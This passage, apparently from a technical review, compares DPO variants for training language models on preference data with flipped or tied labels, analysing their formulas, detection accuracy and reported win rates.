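The argument for wDPO is based on gradient energy, the squared length of a pair's gradient. In the DPO run that Liu and colleagues examined, fewer than 30% of the pairs in a batch eventually accounted for more than half of the energy. Energy was less concentrated with wDPO, but the DPO run lasted three epochs and the wDPO run only one, so the two aren't directly comparable.

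Liu and colleagues later revised the paper and renamed the method CompassDPO. They now describe the same two kinds of intervention as controlling the direction and size of updates. They treat a negative margin as a sign that an update may conflict with what the policy is learning, not as proof that the label is wrong, and they describe mixing the two losses as an alternative to changing the label. This account fits the formula better because pairs with negative margins have large update weights.

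The revision also adds a proof. Suppose a share $\eta$ of pairs has margins of $-m$ or lower and the rest have margins of $m$ or higher. Let $\kappa$ be the average squared gradient of $s$ in the first group relative to the second. The ratio of the two groups' total energies is then at least

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\,\kappa\,e^{2m}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $m = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, the 10% of pairs with negative margins have at least six times the energy of all the others combined. This ratio overstates their effect on training, because an update adds gradients without squaring them. If the margins are exactly −2 and 2, the negative pairs contribute $0.1 \times 0.881 = 0.088$ to the average pull and the positive pairs contribute $0.9 \times 0.119 = 0.107$. The negative pairs have far more influence than their share of the data, but still less than the positive pairs in this example.

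In a run with Llama 3.2 3B, CompassDPO put some weight on the reversed label for 1,469 training pairs. A separate reward model scored the rejected response higher in 1,328 of them (90%), and scored the chosen response only slightly higher in the rest. So few corrections suggest that CompassDPO seldom reversed labels the policy agreed with in this run. The 90% is good evidence that the corrections are selective, but how strong it is depends on how often the reward model contradicts labels across the whole dataset. A reward model can also make the same mistakes as the policy.

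### wDPO's results with flipped labels

Liu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, with up to 30% of its labels flipped at random. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each model's response was safer than the dataset's chosen response:

| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% |
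| rDPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% |
| wDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% |

wDPO had the highest win rate throughout, but most of its lead over DPO existed before anyone flipped a label. The lead shrank from 15.7 points without flips to 13.3 points with 30% flips, although the paper describes the gains under flips as particularly pronounced. A safety classifier gave a more favourable picture. As flips rose to 30%, the share of unsafe responses went from 57% to 69% with DPO, from 17% to 32% with Dr. DPO and from 13% to 22% with wDPO.

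All these scores measure safety, so a model can do well by refusing more often. A CompassDPO experiment that trained Llama 3.2 3B on helpfulness comparisons partly addresses this. CompassDPO's win rate was 81.3%, compared with 80.8% for Dr. DPO and 78.1% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, CompassDPO scored 3.37, slightly above the other two methods but below the starting model's 3.69.

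The revision also tested label flips concentrated in the warm-up, before label correction starts. These did more harm than flips spread over the whole run, but CompassDPO still outperformed DPO.

### PLC-DPO's three states

PLC-DPO treats every label as being in one of three states: keep, flip or tie. It first converts the implicit margin to a standardised margin,

$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\text{sd}}$$

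where $\mu$ and sd are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the margins. Each state then gets a score:

$$\text{keep: } \log\pi_k + \frac{z}{\tau_{\text{dir}}} \qquad \text{flip: } \log\pi_f - \frac{z}{\tau_{\text{dir}}} \qquad \text{tie: } \log\pi_t - \frac{|z|}{\tau_{\text{tie}}}$$

The $\pi$ terms are starting weights, and the two $\tau$ constants (0.55 and 1.15 by default) set how strongly the margin counts. The method exponentiates the scores and scales them to add up to 1, which gives each state a weight. The loss mixes the DPO loss, the reversed DPO loss and a tie loss. The tie loss, $\log(1+e^{|s|})$, pulls the margin towards zero. If no state clearly has the largest weight, the method moves back towards ordinary DPO.

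The average margin $\mu$ rises during training, so subtracting it gives a negative $z$ to a pair with a positive but below-average margin. If the mean and standard deviation are both 1, a pair at $s = 0$, where the margin gives no evidence either way, has $z = -1$. With equal starting weights, its flip weight is 0.91 and its tie weight is 0.06, and the update pushes its margin below zero. Starting weights that favour keeping the label would reduce this effect, but *PLC-DPO* does not list the starting weights in its table of settings.

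The tie state has a related problem. With equal starting weights, the tie weight is highest at $z = 0$, but all three weights are one third there, and PLC-DPO applies plain DPO. At every other value of $z$, either keep or flip has a larger weight than tie.

### How well PLC-DPO finds ties

The researchers replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, and labelled these at random. They compared each method with DPO trained on the same data, averaging over three benchmarks:

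| Tied pairs added | PLC-DPO win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| 0% | 58.3% |
| 5% | 60.7% |
| 10% | 59.7% |
| 20% | 64.4% |
| 30% | 68.5% |

PLC-DPO's advantage grows with the number of ties. Part of this may be DPO getting worse, because the opponent changes with every row.

Judging by the weights, the tie state appears to contribute little. A model trained on the ordinary data gave the added ties an average tie weight of 0.094, compared with 0.084 for the original pairs. The average flip weight differed more, at 0.194 for the added ties and 0.127 for the original pairs. The flip weight was also slightly better at identifying the ties, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.62 for the tie weight, where 0.5 is guessing. This is the expected result of the side effect of subtracting the average margin. In a separate test with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, removing the tie state lowered the average win rate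 only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip state lowered it to 51.6%.

A test on MultiPref gave a similar result without artificial ties. The average tie weight was 0.081 for the 4,413 pairs on which people were unanimous, 0.090 for the 4,774 on which they diverged, and 0.100 for the 1,274 that most often got a tie vote. The averages are in the expected order, and with so many pairs the differences are statistically very clear. But they span only 0.019, and even the pairs most often called ties have, on average, nine tenths of their weight on the other two states. The tie weight is therefore a poor basis for deciding how to treat an individual pair. It also doesn't distinguish indifferent raters from raters with opposite tastes.

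### Does PLC-DPO confirm its own mistakes?

The policy's margins carry some information about which labels were flipped at random. With 20% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO gave flipped pairs an average flip weight of 0.473 and other pairs 0.197. The flip weight separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73, which hardly changed when the warm-up was lengthened to 30%. On 8,000 unaltered pairs, the flip weight also predicted which labels would conflict with a separate reward model's scores, with an AUROC of 0.78.

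The result was much worse when the researchers flipped what they call hard pairs. The AUROC was 0.29 with 5% flips, 0.37 with 10%, 0.49 with 20% and 0.59 with 30%. In the 5% case, flipped pairs had an average flip weight of 0.07 and the others 0.28, so PLC-DPO treated the flipped labels as more reliable than the rest. It also rated "flip" the most likely state for 26% of all pairs. *PLC-DPO* emphasises that the AUROC rises with corruption and warns that the unflipped pairs contain natural errors too. Natural errors could bring the AUROC closer to 0.5, but they don't readily explain a value of 0.29. Self-confirmation would produce this pattern, although the test doesn't establish the cause.

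PLC-DPO still did well on overall scores. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, its average win rate against DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for rDPO, the next best. With 30% of labels flipped in the Nectar dataset, its win rate was 72.3%, compared with 69.3% for ROPO and 54.3% for Dr. DPO. On unaltered Nectar, it was level with DPO. A reward model judged nearly all these comparisons. In a smaller check on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO's win rate was 56.75% and ROPO's was 56.5%.

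### RW-DPO

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label a reliability $w_i$ between 0 and 1. Unlike in the earlier formulas, a high $w_i$ here means that the recorded label counts. Their method, RW-DPO, models the probability of the label as

$$w_i\,\sigma(s_i) + (1-w_i)\,\sigma(-s_i)$$

This is FA-DPO's formula with a flip rate of $1-w_i$, but RW-DPO estimates each $w_i$ directly instead of predicting it from the pair's features. A reliability $w_i$ of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ removes the pair's influence, and 0 reverses the label.

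When every pair has its own free weight $w_i$, a policy that has learned every preference backwards fits the formula as well as a correct one if every $w_i$ becomes $1-w_i$. RW-DPO avoids this by starting from DPO and adding a penalty on $-\log w_i$ for treating a pair as less than fully reliable. The penalty levels off, so it stays finite even for a full reversal.

In practice, RW-DPO divides each margin by a robust estimate of the spread of recent margins and lowers the reliability only if the result is below a cut-off, which was −0.85 in the language-model tests. It doesn't subtract the mean, so a positive margin never lowers a label's reliability. With the settings in those tests, the reliability can't fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO never reversed a label there. At that minimum, a pair with $s = -2$ has an update weight of 0.02 instead of DPO's 0.88, which is close to deleting the pair.

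Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. Suppose the true reward difference $d$ is known and a label is equally likely to be intact or flipped. The best possible test then errs with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry chance that a rater picks the worse response even with no recording error, so a better model can't overcome the limit. Identifying every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires differences of about $\log n$, or roughly 10 for 20,000 pairs. Real datasets contain many closer pairs, so one label per pair isn't enough to identify every flip.

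### Where the corrections land

Luo and colleagues compared the methods on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, training Qwen 2.5 1.5B for two epochs with three random seeds. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. A reward model compared each model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO trained on unflipped labels:

| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
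| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO kept their win rates as flips increased, and the differences between the two are within the variation between seeds. The researchers then audited which pairs each method had corrected. For RW-DPO, they counted a pair's correction as $1-w_i$, and for PLC-DPO as the weight its loss put on the reversed label. The table gives the share of all correction that fell on flipped pairs:

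| Method | 10% flips | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| RW-DPO | 26% | 43% | 51% |

PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than random ones would, since the shares that did so equal the flip rates. RW-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs 1.7 to 2.6 times as often as random ones would. But RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels as less reliable, along with 11 to 13% of the correct ones, and at least half of the labels it flagged were correct.

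The audit conflicts with PLC-DPO's own diagnostics. At 20% random flips, PLC-DPO reports an average flip weight of 0.473 for flipped pairs and 0.197 for the rest, which implies that 38% of the total flip weight fell on flipped pairs, not 20%. The two figures measure slightly different things, since PLC-DPO's diagnostic accumulates weights over training, while Luo and colleagues recomputed them from the final model. By then the policy may have memorised many flipped labels, which would make them harder to detect.

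If one method corrected the right pairs more often than the other but both had the same win rate, finding flips can't be the main reason for that win rate. The one-epoch results support this, because PLC-DPO and RW-DPO outscored DPO even without added flips. They scored 48.5% and 48.8% against the same two-epoch opponent, while DPO scored 37.8%. Natural errors in UltraFeedback may explain some of that gain, but the methods may also change the speed or strength of training. Spreading corrections evenly isn't enough to produce the gain, because cDPO does that and scored below DPO.

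Detection was far better in simulations where a simple linear model generated the preferences. When flips occurred only on very clear preferences, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones, while PLC-DPO flagged 99% and 15%. Precision was much lower with a real language model, which shows how much these methods depend on accurate margins.

### When flips depend on length or another feature

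GAPO looks for the small change to the policy that would lower a pair's margin $s$ the most, and gives less weight to pairs whose margins fall easily. For a change of length $r$ in the parameters, the largest fall is approximately $r\,\|\nabla_\theta s\|$. The method therefore measures how sensitive a margin is to small changes in the parameters, which can't be determined from the margin's sign.

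In GAPO's experiments with flips that depend on length, Dr. DPO performed worse than plain DPO. A likely reason is that the policy learns such flips as a rule, and Dr. DPO then discounts the correct labels that contradict it. A robust margin doesn't solve this, because a bias learned from thousands of pairs can be very stable.

Luo and colleagues' simulations include a similar case, in which flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured error as the angle between the learned and true directions of preference. At a 10% flip rate, the average error was 0.277 radians for DPO and 0.242 for RW-DPO. At 40%, it was 1.016 for DPO and 1.022 for RW-DPO, or about 58 degrees, and no method recovered the right direction.

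### RE-PO and meta-reweighting

RE-PO, from Cao and colleagues, estimates how likely each label is to be correct and then trains on both directions in proportion. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the probability that a recorded label is correct is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(s)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(s) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-s)}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is 0.80 at $s = 0$ and 0.35 at $s = -2$. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the weight on the reversed label stays below $\sigma(-s)$, so a correction of this form weakens a label but never lowers its margin further. This makes it less prone to self-confirmation than full reversal. RE-PO has no tie state, and RE-PO's average win rate against DPO was 49.2% in PLC-DPO's 57 comparisons.

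Meta-reweighted DPO uses a small set of trusted pairs, separate from the noisy dataset, and weights the noisy pairs so that training on them lowers the loss on the trusted set. To first order, a pair is useful if its gradient points in the same direction as the trusted pairs' average gradient. The trusted labels provide a check that doesn't depend on the policy's own margins. The method can also counter length bias if the trusted labels are free of it, but a few dozen trusted pairs may not cover every kind of error.

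### What a margin can tell apart

The table compares how the methods that rely on implicit margins treat two kinds of pair:

| Method | Label that the policy strongly contradicts | Pair with a margin near zero |
|---|---|---|
| wDPO and CompassDPO | Reversed within a budget, or capped | Trained as in DPO, or capped if it is in the high-loss tail |
| PLC-DPO | Mostly reversed | Partly pulled to zero, but often treated as flipped once the average margin has risen |
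| RW-DPO | Weakened, or reversed under other settings | Trained as in DPO |
| RE-PO | Weakened | Trained on both directions, mostly the recorded one |

Only flipped labels need reversing, but none of these methods can distinguish them from correct labels that are hard to learn, labels that reflect a minority taste, or labels from raters who had good reason to choose the shorter response.

The experiments rarely test this, because most of their noise is random flips, the errors that margins detect best. The language models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and automated judges supplied the scores. MultiPref, the only dataset here with several human votes per pair, was used to check PLC-DPO's tie weights but not to train or evaluate a policy. Several labels from each rater would help here too, because a rater with a minority taste would show it again on similar pairs, while accidental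 flips would seldom recur.
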